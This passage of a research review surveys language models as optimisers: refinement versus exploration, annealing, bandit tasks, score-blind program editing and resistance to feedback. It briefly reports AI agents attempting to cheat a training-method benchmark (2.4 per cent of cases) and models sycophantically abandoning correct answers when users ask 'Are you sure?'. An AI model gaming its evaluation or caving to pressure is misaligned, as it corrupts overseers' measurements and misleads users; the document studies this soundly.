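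An experiment that mixed models gives better evidence. The researchers paired two models with similar zero-shot ability, one good at refinement and one worse at it, and let the weaker refiner write some of the new solutions. On the 60-city routes and a bin-packing task, the final score fell steadily as the weaker refiner's share grew. The effect on prompts was smaller and less consistent. The researchers acknowledge that the paired models may also differ in other ways, but the result supports the view that skill at refinement is partly separate from skill at solving a problem in one attempt.

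Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from the nearest earlier solution, did not predict the final result. Novel candidates made a breakthrough more likely only when the round's candidates as a whole were close together. This may be partly because the loop deletes low-scoring solutions, so an unusual candidate that starts badly has no chance to improve. A loop that protected such candidates for a few rounds might benefit more from novelty, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one set of selection rules.

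Most of the 15 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. Newer models may refine solutions more reliably or explore more usefully, so the ranking is out of date and the link between refinement and success needs testing again.

### Should the program ever accept a worse solution?

Li used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to compare hill-climbing with simulated annealing. In one task, the model wrote rules for classifying breast tumours as malignant or benign. In each round, it read an analysis of the current rules' mistakes and proposed a change. The program measured the changed rules' accuracy on validation cases, then used either annealing or "greedy" acceptance, which is ordinary hill-climbing, to decide whether to keep the change.

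Greedy acceptance reached a mean test accuracy of 95.9 per cent in an average of 3.3 rounds, while annealing reached 94.1 per cent in 6.7 rounds. In another task, the model adjusted 12 settings of a program that predicts people's income bracket from census data. The two rules produced almost identical results, but greedy acceptance needed about 13 evaluations and annealing needed about 28.

Li ran each condition only three times and compared the two rules on only two of four tasks. The test set for the tumour task had 114 cases, so the difference in accuracy amounts to about two cases per run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that annealing does harm, but it suggests that annealing was not worth the extra resources on these tasks.

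The annealing runs may also have been too short. Li set the starting temperature so that the program would accept the loss of one validation case with a probability of about 0.85, and lowered the temperature by 30 per cent each round. That probability was still about 0.25 in the seventh round, when a typical run was ending. The runs therefore hardly had the long period at low temperature that annealing needs to climb the peak it has found.

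Li's alternative explanation is that Claude's proposals cluster among conventional solutions. If this small region contains only one peak, annealing has no lesser peak to escape. On the census task, the runs did end with similar settings, even when three copies of the model were told to search in different places. CMA-ES, the classical method that moves a cloud of trial points, found an unusual combination of settings that scored slightly higher than the average greedy run. No language-model run found that combination, and a more tolerant acceptance rule can't accept a solution the model never proposes.

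#### A task where greed was costly

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) got the opposite result in *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics*. They used Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, to write and improve short programs. In one call, the model described the current program's faults, using a record of what the program did when it ran. In another, it proposed three new versions. Simulated annealing then chose which version to build on. They removed parts of this method and measured the scores on four problems after 300 evaluations, averaged over ten runs. Higher scores are better.

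| Version of the method | Maze navigation (out of 30) | Circle packing | Minimising a function | Planning power and hospital repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.8 | 0.952 | 1.511 | 0.654 |
| Greedy acceptance | 21.7 | 0.866 | 1.481 | 0.615 |
| No description of faults | 18.6 | 0.657 | 1.330 | 0.582 |
| Random choice of version | 14.4 | 0.533 | 1.209 | 0.536 |

Greedy acceptance lowered the score by 16 per cent on the maze and 9 per cent on circle packing (fitting circles of the best possible sizes into a space), but by only 2 per cent on the smoother problem of minimising a function. Results also varied more between runs under greedy acceptance, as one would expect if some runs got stuck early.

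On all four of Villuri and colleagues' problems, choosing versions at random hurt the results more than removing the written feedback did. Even with detailed criticism, much of the improvement depended on the program selecting versions by score. They nevertheless describe the feedback as the largest contributor to their results and compare it to a gradient.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why annealing helped in one and not in the other. The maze programs used a special set of 17 instructions, and changing a single instruction could completely alter the robot's route, so the landscape was likely to have many separate peaks. Qwen's training data was also less likely to include good solutions to the maze than Claude's was to include sensible settings for common prediction software, so Qwen's first proposals were probably further from a good peak. Finally, Villuri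 and colleagues had 300 evaluations, enough for about 100 rounds. The temperature reached its minimum after about 35 rounds, which left most of the run for climbing.

These explanations are compatible, and neither study separates them. Running both acceptance rules for 100 rounds with the same two models on both the maze and the tumour task could do so. If annealing helped Qwen but not Claude on the same task, the quality of the proposals would be the likely reason. If it helped both models on the maze and neither on the tumours, the shape of the landscape would matter more.

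The number of attempts also affects which method is best. Villuri and colleagues compared their method, which concentrates on one current solution, with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that keeps a population of solutions. Their method was ahead on seven of eight problems after 300 evaluations, but OpenEvolve was ahead on seven after 1,000. On the maze problem, OpenEvolve took the lead after about 710 evaluations. Their method improved quickly but soon levelled off, while OpenEvolve improved more slowly but kept finding programs with new structures.

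### When the model makes the choice

In the systems above, a program chooses which solutions to build on, whereas in bandit problems the model has to make the choices. In the standard version, several buttons each pay out with a fixed but unknown probability, and the player tries to collect as much as possible over many rounds. Pressing the button with the best record is exploitation, the counterpart of refinement. Pressing another button to learn more about it is exploration.

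Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave models five buttons. One rewarded 60 per cent of presses on average, and each of the others rewarded 40 per cent. A greedy player tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward. The best button has a 40 per cent chance of giving nothing on its first press, which leaves its average at zero. If any other button gives a reward on its first press, that button's average will always stay above zero, so the greedy player will never return to the best one. The probability of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35 per cent.

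Standard algorithms avoid this trap. For example, UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each button's average reward, and the bonus is larger for buttons it has pressed less often. A neglected button's bonus therefore grows until the algorithm tries it again.

GPT-4 behaved more like the greedy player. With a basic prompt, it stopped choosing the best button in more than 60 per cent of runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with many variations of the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored successfully, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and listed the number of presses and average payout for each button. The same prompt failed without the presses and averages. GPT-4 could evidently use these statistics to make sensible choices, but it did not reliably work them out from a long list of results.

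In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why language models explore too little, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Given ten buttons and 50 rounds, the models with 9 and 27 billion weights tried only about 65 per cent of the buttons, even when they reasoned before choosing. Without reasoning, all three sizes tried about 25 per cent. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten rounds.

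The smallest model, with two billion weights, tended to repeat itself. When its history contained many presses of one button, it pressed that button again 96 per cent of the time, even if the payouts were low. Kwon and colleagues found similar copying in small models that saw their own programs. The largest model mostly avoided this habit but was still greedy. The models' written reasoning was correct in 87 per cent of cases, but after correct reasoning they still took the greedy option around 60 per cent of the time.

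Reasoning helps more in newer models, at least on simple problems. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models that reason before answering matched humans in directed exploration, which means choosing an option because little is known about it, but only when payouts stayed fixed. The models explored less effectively than humans when payouts changed over time and a once-poor option could become the best.

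Models also commit early in other settings. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a task in which a model hands work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. The models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one and never reconsidered. The UCB algorithm tried both and then mostly used the better one. According to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the meanings a model associates with the options can also bias its exploration.

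When scores are noisy, a searcher must also choose between measuring a promising solution again and trying a new one. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tests five models on this choice, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, and concludes that they divide their measurements badly. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and their prompt did not mention measurement error. The result may therefore be weak evidence of what they can do with more reasoning and a better prompt.

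The bandit results are consistent with the finding that the best optimisers are local refiners, because the two kinds of problem differ. The buttons in a bandit problem are unrelated, so finding a good one doesn't show where to look next, and its early success may be luck. In route-finding, the length of a route is exact, and routes similar to a good one are usually good too. The route-finding program also keeps 40 solutions, which protects the search if the model would commit to the first good one.

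### Asking for an algorithm by name

Another way to influence a model's search is to tell it which method to use. In the 2024 workshop paper *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, Guo, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to carry out gradient descent, hill-climbing and grid search, which tests every point on a regular grid. The model calculated the scores itself on problems with 3 to 48 variables, and the researchers compared its final loss with that of a correct solution.

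GPT-3.5 did best at gradient descent and worst at hill-climbing. For hill-climbing, it was told to compare every change that raised or lowered one variable by one, and keep the best. Guo and colleagues suggest that it had learned gradient descent well in training but had to follow unfamiliar rules for hill-climbing. The amount of arithmetic may also have mattered. With 48 variables, each hill-climbing step requires calculating the loss for 96 possible changes, whereas a gradient descent step requires one gradient.

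A model can reach a good final loss without following the method. With six variables, GPT-3.5 reached a lower loss than correct gradient descent, although a faithful run should have matched it exactly. Grid search also went surprisingly well with many variables, but a grid with only two values for each of 48 variables has about 280 trillion points. The model cannot have checked them all, so it must have reached its answers some other way. Current models can avoid much of this difficulty by writing and running a program to do the search.

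### Agents that climb a benchmark for days

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley, reported a much larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, a recent model, to find training methods that make other models behave better. The test covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), in small models with two to seven billion weights.

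Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of all methods so far, then proposed a new method and wrote a program to carry it out. After a second model checked the program against the rules, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and all five agents could read the outcome in a shared forum. The search ran until progress stopped, for at most 48 hours.

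The score was designed to discourage narrow gains. For each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of another would get 30 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50 per cent. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

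The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap. All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers found attempts to cheat in 2.4 per cent of cases and excluded them.

#### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

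The humans were at a serious disadvantage, however, because they could not see their scores and revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores per problem, whereas the humans submitted at most seven ideas for each. The experiment therefore shows a long search beating single attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't treat it as a direct comparison of ability.

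The comparison with humans does not include a resampling baseline, so it is harder to tell how much the agents learned from their scores. In a smaller experiment on sycophancy, the agents closed 17 per cent of the gap instead of 23 when they could not read one another's results, and 21 per cent instead of 29 without the survey of earlier research. These figures suggest that shared results and the survey both helped, but each figure comes from a single run.

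#### Narrow searches

The agents mostly refined a few ideas from the existing literature. They used the same basic technique in 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy and 95 per cent of those for power-seeking. On two problems, though, they switched to a different type of training after it proved more effective. The variety of their ideas declined slightly over time while the scores kept rising, and agents that explored more widely did not get better results. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found with much weaker models.

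The agents did not clearly do better or worse in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 that did not. In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a judge model rated as novel. Scores on the target benchmarks were as good as before or better. In a separate test that used simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents' usual search had therefore missed at least one better method, which they found only when they had to explore.

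Early commitment can do more harm when research has no quick score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents working on two open research questions settled on unpromising approaches too soon, even though they couldn't start writing a paper until they had explored for 48 hours or another agent judged that they had explored enough. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a method in about half an hour, so they could recover from a poor first choice far more easily.

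## How much of the improvement comes from what the model already knew?

The agents that searched for training methods took most of their ideas from the existing literature, and their scores still kept rising. This is consistent with the rival account that most of the improvement comes from prior knowledge. A model may propose changes that usually help because it saw many similar problems in training, while the feedback only determines which changes are kept.

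The model's prior knowledge could account for much of the improvement. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's changes raise the score by one point, the rest lower it, and the program around the model keeps only those that raise it. After 30 rounds, the expected gain is 12 points, even if the model never sees a score. If the changes were random and only one in a thousand helped, the expected gain would be 0.03 points. The program selects changes in the same way in both cases, so the whole difference comes from prior knowledge. Li's finding that the first round of proposals brought most of the gain fits this account.

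Researchers can test how much of the improvement comes from prior knowledge by giving the model problems it knows little about, or by hiding the scores from the model and letting only the surrounding program use them.

### Minimising an unknown function

Redko and colleagues asked three models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to minimise functions without telling them what the functions were. The prompt contained the allowed range and every earlier attempt with its loss. Each search lasted 50 trials.

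They compared the models with CMA-ES, a classical method that moves a cloud of trial points towards the best results and stretches it in the directions that brought progress. CMA-ES starts each problem with no knowledge of the function.

The problems came in four sets. One contained 100 synthetic functions built from powers and sine waves. Another contained 100 problems where the task was to recover two hidden settings of a physical system, such as a pendulum or an electrical circuit. The other two sets were standard benchmarks with two and five variables, and each had 48 problems.

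Two measures describe how the methods searched. Coverage is the area of the circle centred on the average of all the trial points and reaching the farthest one, as a share of the search area. (With five variables, it is a share of volume instead.) A single distant trial can therefore raise coverage greatly. Straightness is the distance between the first and last trials divided by the total length of the path. For example, someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has walked 7 km but is 5 km from the start, a straightness of 5/7, or 0.71. A straight line scores 1, and a random walk of 50 trials scores about 0.14.

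The table shows averages over the three models.

| Problems | Wins, model v. CMA-ES | Coverage, model v. CMA-ES | Straightness, model v. CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 82 v. 18 | 35% v. 45% | 0.62 v. 0.16 |
| Physical systems | 40 v. 60 | 22% v. 71% | 0.68 v. 0.17 |
| Benchmark, two variables | 26 v. 22 | 26% v. 37% | 0.66 v. 0.18 |
| Benchmark, five variables | 13 v. 35 | 20% v. 41% | 0.53 v. 0.11 |

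The models tended to search along fairly straight paths in a small region. Redko and colleagues attribute their easy success on synthetic functions to the functions' many local minima, since a greedy search can do well by descending to the nearest one. It also helped that each function is the absolute value of a formula F(x, y), so the loss is zero along a whole curve wherever F changes sign. A search that keeps going in one direction has a good chance of crossing such a curve. In the physical problems, the best settings are an isolated point, which is much easier to miss.

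Some of the losses are stronger evidence than others. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 60 would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The result with five variables is much clearer, and the models fell further behind with more trials. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 12 to 36 after 50 trials and 5 to 43 after 100. On the two-variable benchmark, the models and CMA-ES were about equal, so the results do not show that language models are generally worse than classical methods.

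In another experiment, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points with their losses and asked it to continue the search. Every model's next proposal was closest to the best of the ten points, even though the prompt didn't mark that point. Adding an instruction to search like a Bayesian optimiser, which would also try little-explored regions, made no difference. The models therefore used the scores, at least well enough to find the lowest. Kwon and colleagues found that reversing the scores made little difference in programming tasks, where a model can judge the old attempts without them. A model can't do this when the only information about a point is its loss.

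The models' written reasoning often described this strategy as an approximate gradient method. Redko and colleagues suggest that a model with no knowledge of the function relies on its general knowledge of optimisation, particularly on refining the best point so far. The prompt may also have encouraged this. It gave the number of the current trial but not the total, so the models couldn't tell whether they had enough trials left to explore.

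More exploration didn't help by itself. Putting a model inside a tree search that forced it to spread out raised average coverage to between 79 and 96 per cent, but the plain models still won slightly more often on the physical systems. A hybrid called Centaur lets the model override some of CMA-ES's proposals, and CMA-ES then learns from the results. It beat the plain models 67 to 33 on physical systems and 38 to 10 on the five-variable benchmark.

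### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Redko and colleagues then used a practical task where they could vary how much a model was likely to know. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers usually write kernels in CUDA. TVM IR, the internal code of a compiler called TVM, is much rarer than CUDA in a large public collection of code. Two of the models were also less certain when writing TVM IR, spreading their probability over more possible next tokens than in CUDA.

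In each of five rounds, a model wrote a kernel, the program compiled and ran it, and further model calls turned any errors or timings into advice for the next attempt. The four sets of 100 kernels covered two levels of difficulty and two ranges of input size. The table shows the average percentage of kernels that compiled and gave correct results.

| Model | CUDA, round 1 → 5 | TVM IR, round 1 → 5 |
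|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43 → 53 | 47 → 36 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 11 → 20 | 56 → 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47 → 64 | 65 → 50 |

The CUDA figure rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, and the TVM IR figure fell in all 12. Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when a model has strong prior knowledge of the language and hurts when it doesn't.

The results could also come from other differences between the two tasks. In CUDA, the model had to translate a PyTorch description into a new kernel. In TVM IR, it started from a slow but correct program, and the prompt required at least one change every round, which gave it many chances to break the program. These differences would explain why Qwen3-Coder-Next did far better at first in the unfamiliar language than in the familiar one. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in more than the language,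 so the contrast can't prove that familiarity was the cause.

The falling figures are also for the fifth program, not the best of the five. A larger share of kernels improved on their first version at some point in TVM IR than in CUDA. A loop that kept the best version of each kernel would therefore have made progress in both languages.

Kernel settings provide more direct evidence that the models draw on prior knowledge. A kernel divides its work among parallel threads, and the best number of threads depends on the size of the input. When the researchers asked two models for kernels at ten different input sizes, the models kept choosing the same few thread counts. For one kernel that combines several operations, about 80 per cent of the programs used 256 threads. Repeating the size at the end of the prompt, with an instruction to optimise for it, had no measurable effect. On one large input,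 a kernel with 256 threads took 1.76 times as long as the same kernel with 1,024.

These programs came from single attempts, so seeing timings might have corrected the habit. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b saw timings while choosing settings for a fixed piece of CUDA code. It had 50 trials, the same number as a classical method called Optuna-TPE, which found faster settings in 14 of 18 cases. On one type of kernel, 84 per cent of the model's choices for the number of threads fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14 per cent of Optuna-TPE's. The model still searched too narrowly, even with a familiar language and exact feedback.

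The models also did worse against classical search when input sizes were unusual. At the benchmark's original sizes, the TVM IR loop was about as good as MetaSchedule, a search tool that comes with TVM. At much smaller sizes, which are probably rarer in training data, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65 to 71 per cent of cases.

### Improving a program without seeing its score

If prior knowledge supplies most of the useful changes, a loop should still work when the model sees no scores. In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested this with HERO, their system that asks a model for separate edits to a program. The model sees only the task description and the current program. The surrounding code discards edits that cause errors, tests combinations of the rest, and keeps the best one.

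Testing combinations of edits matters because a model without feedback can't be sure which of its edits will help. Suppose it proposes three edits whose effects on the score add together: A (+3), B (+2) and C (−6).

| Edits applied | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | +3 |
| B | +2 |
| C | −6 |
| A and B | +5 |
| A and C | −3 |
| B and C | −4 |
| A, B and C | −1 |

A program that accepts or rejects the whole bundle rejects this one because the score changes by −1, so it loses two good edits because of one bad one. Fu and colleagues call this the weakest-link effect. HERO keeps A and B and gains 5 points. Showing the model the bundle's total score would not solve the problem, since a change of −1 doesn't identify the bad edit.

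If the effects of edits A, B and C add up, testing each edit separately is enough to find the best combination. Testing every combination is more useful when edits interact, for instance when A and B fix the same fault in incompatible ways. But the number of combinations doubles with each new edit, so ten edits give 1,024. When there are too many combinations to test, HERO tests only a sample or uses a less accurate test that needs less compute.

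Fu and colleagues compared HERO with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which show the model earlier programs and their scores. The tasks included writing programs to play Othello and Battleship, each at two levels of difficulty. These are the results with the model Qwen-Plus. Othello scores are the share of games won, and Battleship scores are the share of shots that hit a ship.

| Task | HERO | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Best of independent attempts |
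|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, easy opponent | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Othello, hard opponent | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Battleship, smaller task | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Battleship, larger task | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

HERO's lead was largest against the hard Othello opponent. Fu and colleagues argue that the result of a long game depends on so many moves that a model can't use it to work out what to change. They think the model relies instead on general beliefs about good play, such as the importance of protecting corners in Othello.

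However, the comparison probably favours HERO. Fu and colleagues gave each method the same number of steps, but a single HERO step can test many combinations of edits. Part of HERO's lead may come from this extra testing, which would matter most when good programs are hard to find. The size of the lead also depends on the model. With Kimi K2, HERO won 93 per cent of games against the hard Othello opponent and OpenEvolve won 65 per cent.

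Removing parts of HERO helps separate these influences. When the program had to apply each bundle whole, the score against the hard Othello opponent fell from 0.85 to 0.44, so selecting among edits accounted for much of the gain. But 0.44 is well above the 0.15 that OpenEvolve reached with the same model, even though HERO's model was given no scores. Adding more examples to HERO's context lowered its average over the four games from 0.61 to 0.55. Fu and colleagues report that OpenEvolve did about as well after they removed the scored examples from its prompts, but they give no figures.

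Together, these results are good evidence that a model that knows a subject well can improve programs without seeing their scores. The games are familiar, and so is the task of packing 26 circles into a square, which AlphaEvolve's developers had already used. The experiments don't show that hiding scores would be harmless in an unfamiliar field. Fu and colleagues accept that scores may be the only source of direction when a model has little prior knowledge.

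### When can scores give a direction?

Fu and colleagues support their design by proving that a finite list of scores can't determine a direction for improvement if the relation between programs and scores can take any form. However many programs have been tested, the scores are consistent with either of two untested programs being the better one.

The result is correct, but its assumption is very strong, because it allows two almost identical programs to have completely unrelated scores. Suppose instead that a small edit never changes the score by more than 2. If one program scores 10 and another scores 3, every small edit of the first will score at least 8, and every small edit of the second at most 5. We can now use the scores to choose which program to build on. Hill-climbing needs this second assumption to work well.

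They still don't show which edit to make, because the same range of scores, 8 to 12, applies to every small edit of the better program. To rank the edits, an optimiser needs either a stronger assumption about the shape of the problem or knowledge of what the edits do. A language model often has such knowledge. If it can tell from reading a program that one edit removes a bug, it doesn't need to infer this from past scores.

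Fu and colleagues note that their proof doesn't hold under certain restrictions, such as a limit on how fast the score can change. The proof also applies to every method that learns from scores, including CMA-ES, which beat the models on the five-variable problems. It therefore can't explain why language models in particular might use scores badly.

### Numerical problems with known solutions

In a study published in October 2026, Guo and Bereyhi tested two fairly small models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on problems where the model is given the whole objective as well as the feedback. The main task was to divide a fixed amount of power among radio channels to send as much data as possible.

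Engineers solve this problem by "water-filling", which adds power to the quietest channels until noise plus power is equal in every channel used. If three channels have noise levels of 1, 2 and 5, and there are 3 units of power to allocate, the common level is 3. The first channel gets 2 units, the second gets 1, and the third gets none because its noise is already above that level.

On single attempts, the models did well with small problems and got worse as the number of channels grew. At 90 channels, about half of o4-mini's answers were valid, meaning they had the right format and length and stayed within the power limit. Gemini's answers were valid more than half the time up to 170 channels. At 190 channels or more, none of Gemini's single answers was optimal.

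Many of the wrong answers had the right structure. In one case with 150 channels and 60 units of power, o4-mini assigned amounts such as 0.595 to channels where the correct value was 0.591, and exceeded the limit by about 0.45. Gemini exceeded the limit in a similar case by only 0.01. The models had evidently found the right kind of solution but couldn't do the arithmetic exactly. In larger problems, the most common error was a list of the wrong length.

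Guo and Bereyhi also tested less familiar structures. One task was to maximise the data sent per unit of power, which standard methods solve as a series of water-filling problems. With 40 channels, o4-mini found the optimum in only about 3 per cent of cases. Another task was to find the point nearest to a given point while satisfying several constraints. The numbers were random, so they were unlikely to match any textbook example. Gemini produced a valid answer in 93 per cent of cases with 30 variables but in only 13 per cent with 60, even with up to five attempts.

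They attribute these differences partly to familiarity. However, the last task requires a weighted sum of all the variables to match a required value almost exactly, whereas the first only sets an upper limit on a plain sum. When Gemini did satisfy the constraints, its answers were usually optimal, so its main difficulty on that task may have been accurate arithmetic rather than an unfamiliar structure. The prompt for the main task also stated that balanced levels give a higher total, so it supplied some of the relevant knowledge.

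#### What the feedback repaired

Guo and Bereyhi then allowed up to five attempts and gave the model a message after each failure, such as the list's actual and required lengths or a note that the total power was over the limit. With this help, o4-mini produced valid answers in more than half of the cases up to 130 channels, and Gemini in more than 90 per cent of cases at 200 channels.

The experiment did not include a comparison with five attempts made without feedback. With up to 400 channels, Gemini's single answers were valid at least a third of the time. If every case were equally hard, five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one valid answer in 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent, of cases. At a rate of 40 per cent, they would do so in about 92 per cent. The extra attempts alone could therefore explain most or all of Gemini's gain in validity at 200 channels.

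The messages may still have helped. A model told that its list has 148 entries instead of 150 can correct the length, and some cases are probably hard enough that independent attempts would keep failing. But the model would then be repairing a specific error rather than using the score to guide a search.

### Facts the model does not have

These experiments mostly used familiar subjects or bare scores, but feedback may matter more when it contains facts the model couldn't have known. Some of the largest gains came from feedback of this kind, such as rewards for meaningless category codes and simulated chemical properties in the molecule experiment. The maze score also fell by more than a quarter when Villuri and colleagues removed the description of a program's faults, which was based on a record of the program's run.

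Similarly, in the kernel experiments, the models rarely wrote valid TVM IR code without a guide to it, so Redko and colleagues added one to the prompts. Much of the guide consists of compiler error messages and the mistake that causes each one, so it works like feedback collected from earlier failures. The guide evidently had a large effect, although the researchers give no figures for it.

Redko and colleagues also compared their five-round loop with a method that wrote five kernels independently, then wrote a sixth using comments on all of them. Both used about the same number of model calls. The loop improved more kernels, except in CUDA at the original input sizes, where the two methods were about equal. The models probably knew most about this setting, so feedback should add least here if its value lies in supplying missing facts. But the loop had more chances to succeed, because the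 researchers counted an improvement in any of rounds two to five, while for the other method they counted only the sixth kernel.

Missing facts can also come from outside both the weights and the feedback. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes LEON, a system that proposes treatments for individual patients. LEON can't try treatments on the patient, so it scores them with a simulation, which may be wrong for patients unlike those in the data used to build it. It therefore gives the model material from sources such as medical textbooks along with the scored proposals. It also favours treatments that the model proposes consistently, on the assumption that consistency reflects support from medical knowledge. Across five tasks, LEON ranked 1.2 on average in a comparison with ten other methods. In this design,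 knowledge acts as a check on the feedback, so it can help that the model doesn't simply follow the scores.

Feedback that supplies facts helps only if the model can use them. A compiler message is much more useful to a programmer who knows the language than to one who doesn't, and Redko and colleagues interpret the decline in TVM IR in the same way. Their experiment can't confirm this because the two languages had different starting points. A better test would give models the same correct starting program in both languages and replace the error messages in half of the runs with messages from unrelated programs. If prior knowledge determines whether feedback is useful, genuine messages should help much more in CUDA than in TVM IR. If feedback mainly fills gaps in knowledge, they should help more in TVM IR.

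## Why do models ignore some weak signals and overreact to others?

Even a model that knows enough to use its feedback may respond to it badly. A gradient follower would react strongly to clear evidence of an error and hardly at all to a message without information, but language models often do neither. Some repeat a wrong answer after ten rounds of accurate criticism, and others abandon a right answer because a user asks, "Are you sure?"

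### Good feedback with too little effect

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models feedback that was close to ideal. One model, the solver, attempted a problem, and a second model with access to an almost complete correct answer wrote feedback on the attempt. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds. The problems ranged from competition maths to general knowledge, and the solvers included Claude 3.7 and several Llama models. Accuracy rose but levelled off below what feedback of this quality should allow.

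The content of the feedback did matter. The Llama models did worst when they learned only whether they were right, better when they also reflected on their own mistakes, and best when a stronger model wrote the feedback.

To find out whether the feedback was at fault, Jiang and colleagues had another model label the main cause of failure for each problem that Claude 3.7 never solved. These labels matched human annotators' labels 96 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of unsolved problems that went unsolved mainly because the solver failed to use the feedback.

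| Problems | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 100 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 100 | 100 |

Flawed feedback explains most of the remaining failures, including about 30 per cent of all failures on MMLU-Pro, so conditions were not quite ideal. The percentages are shares of the failures, not of all problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the figure of 100 per cent there may represent only a few failures.

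The failures are more surprising on multiple-choice questions. A GPQA question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it ignored everything else in the feedback. Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent repeats with two Llama 4 models. In each round, the model wrote 25 answers, and a program discarded those already tried and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy improved but still fell short of the target. With four options and ten rounds, this procedure should fail only if the 25 answers often contain nothing new. Making the model's choices more random in each round did little by itself.

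The researchers tested several explanations for why models resist feedback. Models were no more resistant on familiar subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and hardly more resistant on problems that needed more reasoning steps. Different models also resisted feedback on different questions. Only confidence predicted resistance. To measure it, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated their semantic entropy, which is low when the answers agree and high when they vary. Feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors at the lowest entropy, but 40 to 80 per cent at higher levels.

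However, they sampled these answers with the feedback already in the context. If 50 answers written after the feedback all agree on the same wrong option, the next answer will almost certainly be wrong too. The measure therefore partly describes the resistance it is supposed to explain. Measuring confidence before giving the feedback would avoid this problem.

The solvers also reported understanding the feedback more than 95 per cent of the time and being willing to update their view more than 96 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues call this a failure of self-assessment, but the solvers may have answered "yes" only because that is the usual reply to such questions.

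Feedback has a substantial effect in other settings. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a user's feedback, so the gains can't come merely from a second attempt. On 1,000 naturally occurring cases, a large model fixed the problem 70 per cent of the time without feedback and 89 per cent with it, while a small model went from 26 to 53 per cent. Feedback removed about 63 per cent of the large model's remaining failures and 36 per cent of the small model's. By this measure the large model made better use of feedback, although the small model gained more percentage points.

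### "Are you sure?"

In 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models' answers by asking "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average across seven tasks, and that their accuracy fell. Giving way to a user without new evidence is a form of sycophancy.

Newer models differ widely. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 correct answers to 174 after the same question, because it corrected seven wrong answers and changed two correct ones to wrong ones. Another model fell from 133 correct answers to 67. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested reasoning models with eight rounds of varied pushback. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 rarely abandoned a correct answer after simple questioning, but across all the models, half of the failures followed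 either simple questioning or an appeal to authority, consensus or agreement.

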